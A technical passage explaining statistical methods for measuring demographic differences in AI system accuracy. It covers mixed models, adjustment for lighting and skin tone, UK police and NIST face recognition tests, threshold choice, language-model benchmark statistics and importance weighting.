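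The main reply to the objection is that people bear the errors whatever the cause. Herlihy and colleagues argue that in speech recognition, worse sound in one group's recordings does not lessen the harm to its members, though it does mean the developer should work on noise. In the example above, 19% of the second group receive a wrong answer even if no classifier could do better. A hospital deciding whether to use the classifier on them needs that raw figure. The controlled comparison then helps it decide whether to retrain the classifier, order another test for ambiguous cases or send those cases to a doctor.

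Groups also overlap, which makes causes harder to identify. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that mammography models missed more abnormalities where the breast tissue was distorted, even after allowing for race, age and breast density. Race and density were not significantly associated with missed abnormalities.

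## Statistical models that separate overlapping conditions

Suppose a face recognition system is 99% accurate on photographs taken in good light and 90% accurate on those taken in poor light, whoever is in them. In the test data, 80% of group A's photographs were taken in good light, but only 20% of group B's were. The system will be 97.2% accurate for group A (0.80 × 99 + 0.20 × 90) and 91.8% for group B, a gap of 5.4 points that is due entirely to lighting.

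Splitting the results by both group and lighting would reveal this. But with seven or eight covariates, most of the strata would be nearly empty, so testers need other ways to compare similar inputs.

### Matching, standardisation and regression

Suppose the test has 1,000 photographs from each group. To match them, the tester pairs photographs from group A with photographs from group B taken in the same light. Group A has only 200 photographs in poor light and group B has only 200 in good light, so matching keeps 400 from each group. Accuracy on the matched photographs is 94.5% for both groups, so the gap disappears, but matching discards 1,200 of the 2,000 photographs.

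In standardisation, the tester keeps all the photographs and reweights each group's results to the same mix of light. With equal shares of good and poor light, both groups again score 94.5%. The choice of mix matters if light affects the groups differently. If group B's accuracy in poor light were 85% instead of 90%, the standardised gap between the groups would be 1 point with 20% of photographs in poor light and 4 points with 80%.

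Regression estimates the effects of group and lighting together:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (poor light) + β₂ × (group B)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. In the original example, β₀ is 99, β₁ is −9 and β₂ is 0. If the tester leaves out the lighting, β₂ becomes −5.4. Regression can handle many covariates at once, including continuous ones such as age, but it also produces estimates for conditions the data don't cover. If every photograph of group B were in poor light, matching couldn't compare the groups in good light. The regression above would still predict group B's accuracy there, by assuming that light affects both groups equally.

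### When to adjust for lighting

Suppose group A mostly enrolled at an office with good lamps and group B at one with bad lamps. The causes then run like this:

group ← office → lighting → error

Lighting is a confounder here because it affects errors and is linked to the group through the choice of office. Strictly, the office is the common cause, and adjusting for lighting blocks the office's influence. This adjustment is right if the tester wants to know how the system would treat the two groups at the same office.

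Now suppose everyone uses the same office, but the camera underexposes darker skin, and group B has darker skin:

group → brightness of the face in the image → error

Brightness is now a mediator, a step on the path from group to error. Adjusting for it removes the gap from the table, but group B still gets 91.8% in the office. The adjusted figure estimates the gap that would remain if the camera exposed everyone equally well, which is useful to a company that supplies only the matching software. An airport buying the camera and software together needs the unadjusted gap, because it includes the camera's effect.

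Both paths can operate in the same data, so a tester should record the room's lighting separately from the brightness of the face in the image. Adjusting for the room's lighting removes differences between offices without hiding how the camera renders different skin tones.

In a presentation on biometric tests, Sirotin and Vemury (2021) ask whether the algorithm is biased or the images are different when a system performs worse on people whose height also lowers image quality. If the camera is too low for tall people, the sensible remedy is to move it, but a model that adjusts for image quality would hide the problem.

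### The mixed model

A straight-line regression can predict accuracies above 100%. Testers who record each answer as right or wrong therefore usually model the log-odds of a right answer. When each person supplies many answers, they add a term for the person:

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ᵢⱼ + … + βₖxₖᵢⱼ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, τ²)

- pᵢⱼ is the probability that the system gets comparison j of person i right. The left side is the log-odds. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is 2.20.
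- β₀ is the log-odds for a typical person when every covariate is zero, for example in good light and without glasses.
- x₁ᵢⱼ to xₖᵢⱼ are the covariates. Each β is the change in log-odds when its covariate rises by one unit and the others stay the same. These are the fixed effects.
- uᵢ is the random effect, which measures how much easier or harder person i is to recognise than the covariates predict. The model assumes that these values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and estimates τ² from the data.

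In the example, poor light lowers the odds from 99 to 9, so its coefficient is ln 9 − ln 99 = −2.40. For someone who is hard to recognise, with uᵢ = −2.40, the system is 90% accurate in good light and 45% accurate in poor light. The same coefficient therefore lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points for a typical person and by 45 for this person, which makes coefficients hard to interpret until the tester converts them into probabilities for a stated kind of person.

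*Linear and Generalized Linear Models for Analyzing Face Recognition Performance* (Beveridge, Givens and colleagues, 2006) introduced mixed models to the testing of face recognition. The random effect accounts for the fact that one person's results tend to be correlated. Accounting for this can matter a great deal. *Using a generalized linear mixed model to study the configuration space* (Givens, Beveridge and colleagues) found that differences between people were a dominant source of variation in tests of an early face recognition algorithm.

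### Three algorithms from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge

In *Factors that Influence Algorithm Performance*, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2009) applied a mixed model to three algorithms from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a research competition of the mid-2000s. They estimated how gender, age, expression, image resolution, focus and other covariates changed the verification rate, the share of same-person pairs that an algorithm accepts.

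Colorado State University's *Face Recognition Grand Challenge Study* used data from 351 people, with 8 probe images and 16 reference images of each, giving 128 pairs per person. After removing a few faulty records, the researchers had 44,920 outcomes for each algorithm, or 134,760 in total. They also excluded the only person who wore glasses in the controlled images, because no model could have separated the effect of glasses from the effect of that person's face.

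The verification rate varied more with the covariates than between the two best algorithms. If a buyer compares one supplier's score on young, sharply focused faces with another's on a more difficult mix, the difference may therefore be due more to the photographs than to the algorithms.

Almost no covariate affected all three algorithms in the same way and to the same degree, so a tester has to fit the model again for each new algorithm. The study's coefficients describe only those three, which are now some twenty years old. Phillips and colleagues highlight evidence that enrolling people with a smile works best, but that finding has limited support. In *A Meta-Analysis of Face Recognition Covariates*, Lui, Bolme and colleagues (2010) found universal agreement that a change of expression between two images hurts recognition, but too little evidence to prefer any particular expression. They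 also could draw no clear conclusion about race.

Effects may be more stable across images than across algorithms. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) describes an earlier mixed-model study that divided faces into three levels of difficulty and found many of the same effects at each level.

### A covariate that stood in for another

A covariate can predict errors well without causing any. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2006 Experiment 4 Covariate Study*, Beveridge, Givens and colleagues (2008) compared photographs taken in hallways and outdoors with mugshots of the same 345 people. As a measure of focus, they used edge density, the strength of the edges in the face region, which is low in blurred images. Verification was better when edge density was low, which, taken literally, meant that out-of-focus photographs were of higher quality.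 Outdoors, the estimated verification rate ranged from about 90% to about 10%, depending on edge density and the size of the face.

Phillips, Flynn and colleagues (2009), in *Overview of the Multiple Biometrics Grand Challenge*, include a study that tested another explanation. Many of the photographs with high edge density showed faces outdoors in harsh sun, which casts sharp shadows. The researchers built a program that estimates how far the light comes from the side, using pictures of 68 people under 24 kinds of lighting. They then compared four mixed models:

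1. A baseline with covariates such as gender, race, face size and glasses.
2. The baseline plus edge density.
3. The baseline plus lighting direction.
4. The baseline plus both.

A model using only lighting was better at predicting which pairs the face recognition algorithms would get right than a model using only edge density, and adding edge density to the lighting model brought no improvement. Edge density and a better measure of focus both had almost no effect once the model included lighting. The estimated verification rate was about 95% with light from the front and about 65% with the strongest side light.

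This explanation is more useful to someone running a checkpoint, who can move a lamp but has no obvious way to lower edge density. But it is based on photographs that were not taken under planned conditions, as they would be in a factorial experiment, so something else that accompanies side light could account for part of the loss.

### Skin tone and the camera

Race labels may stand in for skin tone in the same way. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, examined 11 commercial systems at the 2018 Biometric Technology Rally, a scenario evaluation run by the US Department of Homeland Security. Each system photographed 363 volunteers, and one commercial algorithm compared the photographs with reference images. The researchers estimated each volunteer's skin reflectance from the enrolment photographs. They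 then used linear models to relate skin reflectance, gender, age, eyewear and height to transaction times and to the similarity scores for pairs of images of the same person.

Darker skin was associated with slower transactions and lower scores. Skin reflectance had the strongest effect of all the covariates and predicted the results better than the volunteers' self-reported race. Its effect on scores varied between systems and was almost negligible for the most accurate one. Since the same algorithm compared all the images, this variation must come from how the systems captured them. Including reflectance in the model does not hide the camera's contribution to the gap, because reflectance in the enrolment photograph describes the person and not the test photograph.

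Sirotin and Vemury extended the analysis to 148 combinations of camera and algorithm from the 2019 and 2020 rallies. For each combination, they used a statistical procedure to choose the covariates that best explained the scores. Face lightness appeared in 61% of the resulting models and race in 6%, and every model with race also included lightness. Gender appeared in 46% of the models when the reference photographs came from earlier days, but in less than half as many when they came from the same day, possibly because women's appearance changes more between visits. Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* (2023) reports that a later DHS report on 158 combinations found lower scores for darker skin in 57% of models.

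A lower score causes an error only if it falls below the threshold. Sirotin (2022) reports that at a later rally, the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, while the worst had a 10% difference by skin tone.

### A face detector that missed darker faces

A system produces no scores to analyse for people whose faces it never captures. *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two automatic camera kiosks on 624 volunteers before the kiosks were broadly deployed. System A failed to get a usable photograph of 2 people, and System B failed for 44. Each person used each kiosk once, so the researchers needed no random effect and fitted an ordinary logistic regression. The regression kept skin lightness, head coverings, glasses and age as predictors of System B's failures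 and dropped race, sex and height.

The kiosk failed for 9.4% of Black volunteers and 4.0% of white volunteers. The model still leaves out race because skin lightness, which differs between the groups, predicts the failures better.

The researchers suspected System B's face detector, the software that finds a face in the image. They ran three freely available detectors on System A's photographs. A method from the OpenCV library, of the same kind that System B used, missed 8.4% of faces, one from the Dlib library missed 4.0%, and a neural network missed none. For the OpenCV method, the fitted model for someone without glasses or a head covering is

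log-odds of a miss = −4.00 − 1.00 × L

where L is skin lightness in standard deviations from the average. For the darkest skin in the sample, L was −2.87, so the log-odds are −1.13 and the probability of a miss is about 24%. For the lightest, L was 1.89 and the probability is 0.3%. The first figure has a standard error of 8 points, because few volunteers were near that end of the range, but the direction of the effect is clear.

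The neural network found every face in the same photographs, so they contained enough information and the misses were due to the older detector. All three detectors found almost everyone in the carefully lit enrolment photographs, so a developer who tested only on such images would not have seen the older detector's failures.

Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) describes the results DHS has since reported for the units at US airport checkpoints. In tests in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers, face capture and recognition each worked more than 99% of the time, with no significant variation by age, gender, race or skin tone. According to MeriTalk, the same review found that a prototype for a faster lane captured faces between 88% and 97% of the time, and less often for people with darker skin.

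### Brightness and hairstyle

The gap can also be in the opposite direction. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied US mugshots in which pairs of photographs of the same person had lower similarity scores for Caucasian women than for African American women. They measured the gap by d′, the distance between the two groups' score distributions relative to their spread. Many of the Caucasian women's photographs were overexposed, which erases detail from the face.

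The first comparison matched pairs from the two groups on the difference in brightness between each pair's two images. The gap between the groups, measured by d′, was 24.2% smaller than in the full data for the 10,000 most evenly lit pairs per group, and 46.8% smaller for the 1,000 most evenly lit. Restricting both groups to certain pairs with more varied brightness across the face reduced the gap by 57.6%. A stricter method, which matched the whole distribution of brightness across the groups, reduced it by only 27% to 33%. At least two-fifths of the gap therefore remained in every balanced comparison. Scores also rose in both groups because the selection favoured easier pairs, so these results do not describe ordinary mugshots.

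Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, removed much more of an accuracy gap by balancing hairstyles. In their mugshots, women had more false matches and more false non-matches than men. Women's hair covered more of the face, while their image-sorting software found facial hair in 70% of the photographs of Caucasian men and 90% of those of African American men. A bearded man and a clean-shaven one look less alike than two clean-shaven men, which helps the system tell men apart. When they left out bald and bearded men and balanced the share of the face covered by hair, the gender gap largely disappeared for two algorithms, one of them trained on equal numbers of men and women.

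*Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) had also found that women's hair hides more of the face, but attributed part of the problem to women's faces varying less from one another. The later result suggests that beards explain much of that apparent difference. The balanced sample is unusual, though. The software recognised only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African American men as clean-shaven, so the analysis excluded many men it could have kept.

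Hairstyle is more a mediator than a confounder here, since it differs between men and women wherever they are photographed. Developers can use the balanced result to find the cause, and it suggests asking people to move hair off their faces, but the error rate stays the same for women who arrive at a gate with their usual hair.

### NIST AI 800-3 and language models

The same kind of model can describe test questions instead of people. The random effect then belongs to the question and measures its difficulty. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applied it to 22 large language models on three benchmarks. These were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published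 the report in February 2026 as AI 800-3.

Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, two quantities that people often conflate when they report a single percentage. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark might have included.

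Suppose a language model always answers the same 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and always gets the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80% every time the test is run, but another 200 questions of the same kind might be easier or harder. If the 200 are a random sample, the standard error of generalized accuracy (accuracy on all questions of that kind) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that one is better at such questions in general.

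If its assumptions hold, the mixed model often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than a simple average does. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on simple tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. A set of models averaged about 83% on both. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more on the table task, while repeating runs would help more on the logic task. On GPQA-Diamond, question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the models found the questions, so adjusting for such ratings may correct for very little.

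Neither kind of accuracy covers conditions that are missing from the population of questions. If every question is in English, the language column has the same value in every row, so the regression cannot separate the effect of language from β₀.

A benchmark with several languages allows a cautious prediction for a new one. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes models with random effects at several levels, such as questions within subjects. A tester could add a random effect for language. Suppose accuracy in a typical language is 90%, and the log-odds vary between languages with a standard deviation of 1. The model then predicts accuracy between about 56% and 98% in another language, even before allowing for uncertainty in the standard deviation. That range assumes that the new language resembles a random draw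 from the same population as the tested ones. If the tested languages were all widely spoken, with plenty of text on the web, the range may be far too optimistic for a language with little written text.

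## Face recognition tests at a fixed threshold

Lighting, hair and skin tone can change a similarity score, yet most face recognition systems use one threshold for everyone. If pairs of strangers in one group score slightly higher than pairs in another, the first group can have many times as many false matches.

### A small shift in the tail

Suppose non-mated scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the mean is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. A developer sets the threshold using group A alone, then applies it to both groups.

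| False match rate chosen for A | Threshold | False match rate in B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 69% | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.064% | 6.4 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 0.00105% | 10.5 times |

The shift is the same in every row, but it has a larger relative effect further into the tail. At threshold t, a shift of δ multiplies the density of scores by exp(δt − δ²/2), which grows exponentially with t. Face recognition needs very low false match rates, so its thresholds are far into the tail, where small shifts have large relative effects. The same problem can arise when a developer chooses a threshold using one country's passport photographs and a customer uses it in another country.

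In a search, the algorithm compares a probe with a whole gallery. The false positive identification rate is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold. If the comparisons are independent and each has a false match rate of f, this rate is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ for a gallery of N people. At the last threshold in the table, with 10,000 references from the probe's own group, the formula gives 1% for group A and 10% for group B. Some search algorithms do not make N separate comparisons, as NIST notes in *FRTE Demographics*, so testers have to measure their searches directly.

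### The UK police search algorithm

British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, for example from CCTV, and the algorithm returns the most similar custody photographs for trained staff to review.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the algorithm behind these searches, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. One custody-style photograph of each volunteer went into a gallery with about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and White women and men. The other photographs provided 3,513 mated searches. For 3,914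 non-mated searches, the laboratory removed the volunteer's photograph from the gallery.

Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, so accuracy was almost perfect for every group. But a search without a threshold always returns candidates, even when the person is not in the gallery. The table shows the results when the laboratory applied thresholds. The true positive identification rate is the share of mated searches that return the right person above the threshold.

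| Group | False positives at 0.70 | At 0.75 | At 0.80 | At 0.85 | At 0.90 | True positives at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
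| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Black women had about 5 times as many false positives as White women at a threshold of 0.70, 12 times as many at 0.75 and nearly 100 times as many at 0.80. A constant shift in scores explains most of this growth. On the probit scale, the two groups' false positive rates are about 1.6 standard deviations apart at both 0.70 and 0.75. If the gap were the same at 0.80, where Black women have a rate of 9.9%, White women would have a rate of about 0.2%. Their measured rate of 0.1% is roughly one false positive in 800 searches, so the ratio of 100 is very imprecise.

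The algorithm produced the most false positives for one group and missed a different group most often. At a threshold of 0.90, no group had any false positives, but the algorithm found only 83.0% of Black men, compared with 90.1% of Black women.

### Testing people instead of searches

Each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, and a volunteer who resembles someone in the gallery may produce false positives with most of their photographs. For Black women at a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. If their 590 or so searches were independent, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. The larger figure fits a calculation that averages each woman's searches, then treats the 60 women as the sample.

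To compare two groups, the laboratory used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the means by its standard error without assuming that both groups vary equally. For Black women and Black men it gives

t = (9.9 − 0.4) / √(2.6² + 0.3²) ≈ 3.6

A difference this large would occur less than once in 1,000 tests if the true rates were equal. For three or more groups, the laboratory used analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. White subjects had a lower rate (0.04%) than Asian subjects (4.0%) and Black subjects (5.5%), and people aged 42 or over had a lower rate than younger people. Women had a higher rate than men (3.8% against 1.5%), but this difference (p = 0.025) would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six main comparisons. The standard error for White subjects equals their rate of 0.04%, which suggests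 that all their false positives came from a single volunteer.

The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the groups do not differ, if their differences are not statistically significant, or if the differences do not matter in use. The second criterion is easier to meet in a small test. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, but the laboratory judged the variation between groups not statistically significant. With several times as many volunteers, the same difference might have been significant.

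### Who appears in the results

In these searches, a false positive mainly affects the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so the mix of groups among them depends on whose pictures the police submit. The laboratory therefore reweighted its searches, first to match the census and then to match police arrest figures.

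At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates when the six groups had equal numbers of probes, 15% with the census mix, and 9% with the arrest mix. The share of searches that returned any false candidate also fell, from 34% with equal groups to 13% with the arrest mix, because White men have few false positives and account for most arrests.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates, arrest mix |
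|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 27% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 9% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 16% |
| White women | 13.3% | 14% |
| White men | 69.2% | 29% |

The laboratory concludes that the mix of probes can affect equitability more than bias in the algorithm does. That is true here for the share of Black women among the candidates. But even with the arrest mix, Black women's share of false candidates is about nine times their share of the probes, while White men's share of false candidates is less than half their share of the probes. The calculation also still uses the test gallery, in which all six groups are equally common. A group with fewer photographs in the national database would have fewer chances of a false match.

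### How police chose the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey describe in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups but also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

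The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office states that, at the setting police use, the algorithm returns the true match in over 99% of searches for people who are in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the true positive rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.80 and 99.5% at 0.75. If the Home Office's figure comes from this test, the police threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, where false positives are common in some groups.

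The fall from 56% to 14% looks much worse than the 7-point drop in true positive rate that the laboratory measured when it raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. Some of the lost matches must have been false, but the police figures do not separate them from the true ones. Image quality probably matters too. The test photographs were in focus, usually showed a face from the front and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred CCTV picture may score much lower against the right person, so a threshold that keeps nearly all true matches in the test could discard many in an investigation. The laboratory notes that a change in image quality may require a different threshold.

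Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some users submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). They also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

The national database is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery. If every added photograph carried the same risk of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2% would grow to about 19%. The laboratory's rates are therefore better for comparing groups and thresholds than for estimating how many searches return false candidates in practice.

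### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the new algorithm's results on the same volunteers and photographs. The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 mated searches. The scores for true matches ran from 3,981 to 18,922, and the highest score in each non-mated search ran from 1,077 to 3,051. Since the two ranges do not overlap, at any threshold between them, such as 3,500, the algorithm finds everyone in this test without a false positive.

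Differences between groups reappear at thresholds outside that gap. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. This is weaker evidence of a difference than the Cognitec test gave, because the variation between the six groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). At a threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, whereas Cognitec's algorithm at 0.90 found a larger share of Black women than of Black men.

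The groups also differ less than before at a similar overall error rate. With Idemia's algorithm, at a threshold where 2% of all searches gave a false positive, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. With Cognitec's, the overall rate was 2.7%, but it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. The photographs were the same, so the difference must come from the algorithms. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a summary of an earlier laboratory test of the algorithm used by London's Metropolitan Police, also reports no variation between groups in this kind of search.

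A perfect result on 401 people does not rule out errors. There were no false positives among the 60 Black women, so the 95% upper bound on the share of Black women who would have one is about 5%. A larger gallery would probably raise the highest non-mated scores, and worse photographs would lower the mated ones, so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 could close in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test states that the recommended settings will also draw on other evidence and that the service will be monitored for accuracy and for differences between groups.

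Each algorithm has its own scale, so customers cannot reuse one algorithm's threshold with another. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the laboratory recommends 0.64 for live recognition, but the lower number does not mean that the live system is more lenient than a Cognitec search at 0.80.

### NIST's tests of demographic differences

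In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces.

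NIST continues to test new algorithms that compare two photographs at a time. To measure false positives, it pairs high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Five regions, five age groups and two sexes give 50 groups. NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, then applies it to all 50 groups.

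Pairing people from the same demographic group makes the test harder and more realistic. Suppose that pairs from the same group have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and pairs from different groups almost never match. If there are 50 equally common groups, only 1 in 50 random pairs comes from a single group, so the false match rate measured on random pairs would be about 1 in 500,000. Someone who borrows a passport will probably choose one from a person of the same sex and a similar age, so the lower rate would badly understate the risk.

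To measure false negatives, NIST compares medium-quality airport entry photographs with good portraits of the same people. Bad exposure or a camera at the wrong height can lower the similarity scores for these pairs more in some groups than in others, so better lighting and an adjustable camera can reduce the differences in false negatives.

Better photographs do much less to reduce false positives, which NIST attributes mainly to similar facial anatomy. A sharp, well-lit photograph clearly shows the resemblance between two strangers. If an algorithm was trained on few people from a group, it may have learned too little about the features that distinguish them, and their non-mated scores will be higher however good the photographs are. Reflections and glasses can also cause false positives, but only with particular algorithms. Singal reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders,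 persistent demographic disparities* (2026) that the September 2026 results brought new leaders in several tests, but differences between demographic groups persisted.

### Summarising 50 error rates

A buyer cannot easily compare algorithms by reading 50 error rates for each, so NIST also publishes summary measures. The table applies some of them to two invented algorithms, each with error rates for four groups.

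| | Algorithm P | Algorithm Q |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per million, by group | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 1, 1, 1, 10 |
| Worst rate divided by best | 10 | 10 |
| Worst rate divided by geometric mean | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Average distance from geometric mean, in powers of ten | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.22 | 0.52 |

The worst-to-best ratio is easy to understand, but it leaves out every group in between. It also depends heavily on the best group's rate, which may be close to zero. In the Cognitec test at a threshold of 0.80, White men had no false positives, so the ratio is undefined.

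The geometric mean of K rates is the Kth root of their product. It suits rates that differ by large factors because one very high rate raises it less than it raises the ordinary average. Dividing the worst rate by the geometric mean shows how far the worst-off group is from a typical one. For algorithm Q, this ratio picks out the one group with a high rate. The average distance from the geometric mean uses the logarithm of each group's rate divided by that mean, so a rate ten times the geometric mean counts as much as a rate one tenth of it.

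The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is based on the differences between all pairs of groups:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2K² x̄)

where xᵢ is the rate in group i and x̄ is the average rate. It is 0 when all the rates are equal and approaches 1 when a single group out of many has all the errors. NIST describes its version as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean, without the 2 in the denominator, so testers should check the formula before comparing published values.

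Multiplying every error rate by 100 would not change any of the four measures, so NIST also lists the rates themselves. ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) is a standard for measuring and reporting differences in biometric performance between demographic groups.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold for everyone. With Cognitec's algorithm, raising the threshold to 0.85 reduced the false positive rate among Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the overall true positive rate fell from 99.0% to 97.4%. Raising it further to 0.90 removed the remaining false positives but lowered the true positive rate for Black men from 95.3% to 83.0%. A higher threshold usually increases the ratio between groups' false positive rates even as it reduces false positives in every group, so reporting only the ratio would make the remedy look harmful.

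Group-specific thresholds are meant to equalise false match rates while adding fewer false non-matches than a higher threshold for everyone would. In the earlier example, suppose that mated scores in both groups have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. At the threshold of 3.72, the false non-match rate is 1.1% in each group. Raising the threshold to 4.22 for group B alone gives both groups a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, but B's false non-match rate rises to 3.8%. Raising it for everyone would increase group A's rate to 3.8% as well. If B's mated scores were also 0.5 higher, its false non-match rate would stay at 1.1% under the separate threshold, so a tester needs both the mated and non-mated score distributions to judge whether separate thresholds are worthwhile.

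In the Cognitec results, a threshold of 0.75 for White women would give a false positive rate of 3.2% and a true positive rate of 98.9%, while a threshold of 0.85 for Black women would give rates of 1.2% and 98.0%. But police would have to judge an unknown person's sex and ethnicity from a picture, and would apply the wrong threshold to anyone they misjudged. Treating people differently by race may also be unlawful. Setting a threshold for each group also requires enough non-mated comparisons (between images of different people) to estimate the tail of the group's score distribution, which is difficult for small groups.

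Score normalisation does not need declared groups. The system compares the probe with a set of strangers, calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of those scores, and replaces each score x with (x − m) / s. For a probe from group B, with m = 0.5 and s = 1, a score of 4.0 becomes 3.5 and no longer passes the threshold of 3.72. This works only if the set contains enough people who resemble the person in the probe. If the set doesn't include group B, m may be too low to remove the false matches. Normalisation also lowers B's mated scores, so it may cause more false non-matches, as a separate threshold may.

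Retraining could remove the shift itself, and the Chinese algorithms in NIST's 2019 study suggest that training data matter. But training on equal numbers of men and women may not be enough. The gender gap that Bhatta and colleagues traced to hairstyles also appeared in such an algorithm. Cognitec's marketing manager says that upgrades since version 5.5 have greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Running the current version, 5.9, on the laboratory's photographs would test that claim. Any new version also needs a new threshold, because retraining can change the scale of the scores.

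## Estimating accuracy where labels are missing

A hospital that installs a classifier may collect thousands of X-rays in the first month, but it can't measure the classifier's accuracy on them until radiologists label them. Until then, the hospital has the old labelled test data, the new unlabelled images and the classifier's answers on both. Several methods use these to estimate accuracy on the new images, and each assumes something about how the new images differ from the old ones.

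### Importance weighting

Importance weighting reuses the old labels. Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss on an input x with label y, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss in use is

E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x) q(y | x) ℓ(x, y)

Under pure covariate shift, q(y | x) = p(y | x). Making that substitution, then multiplying and dividing by p(x), gives

E_q[ℓ] = Σ p(x) p(y | x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × ℓ(x, y) = E_p[w(x) ℓ]

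where w(x) = q(x) / p(x) is the density ratio. The expected loss in use therefore equals the expected loss on the old data after weighting each case by w(x). Dividing by p(x) is only possible if p(x) is above zero for every input that occurs in use, so the old data must be able to contain every such input.

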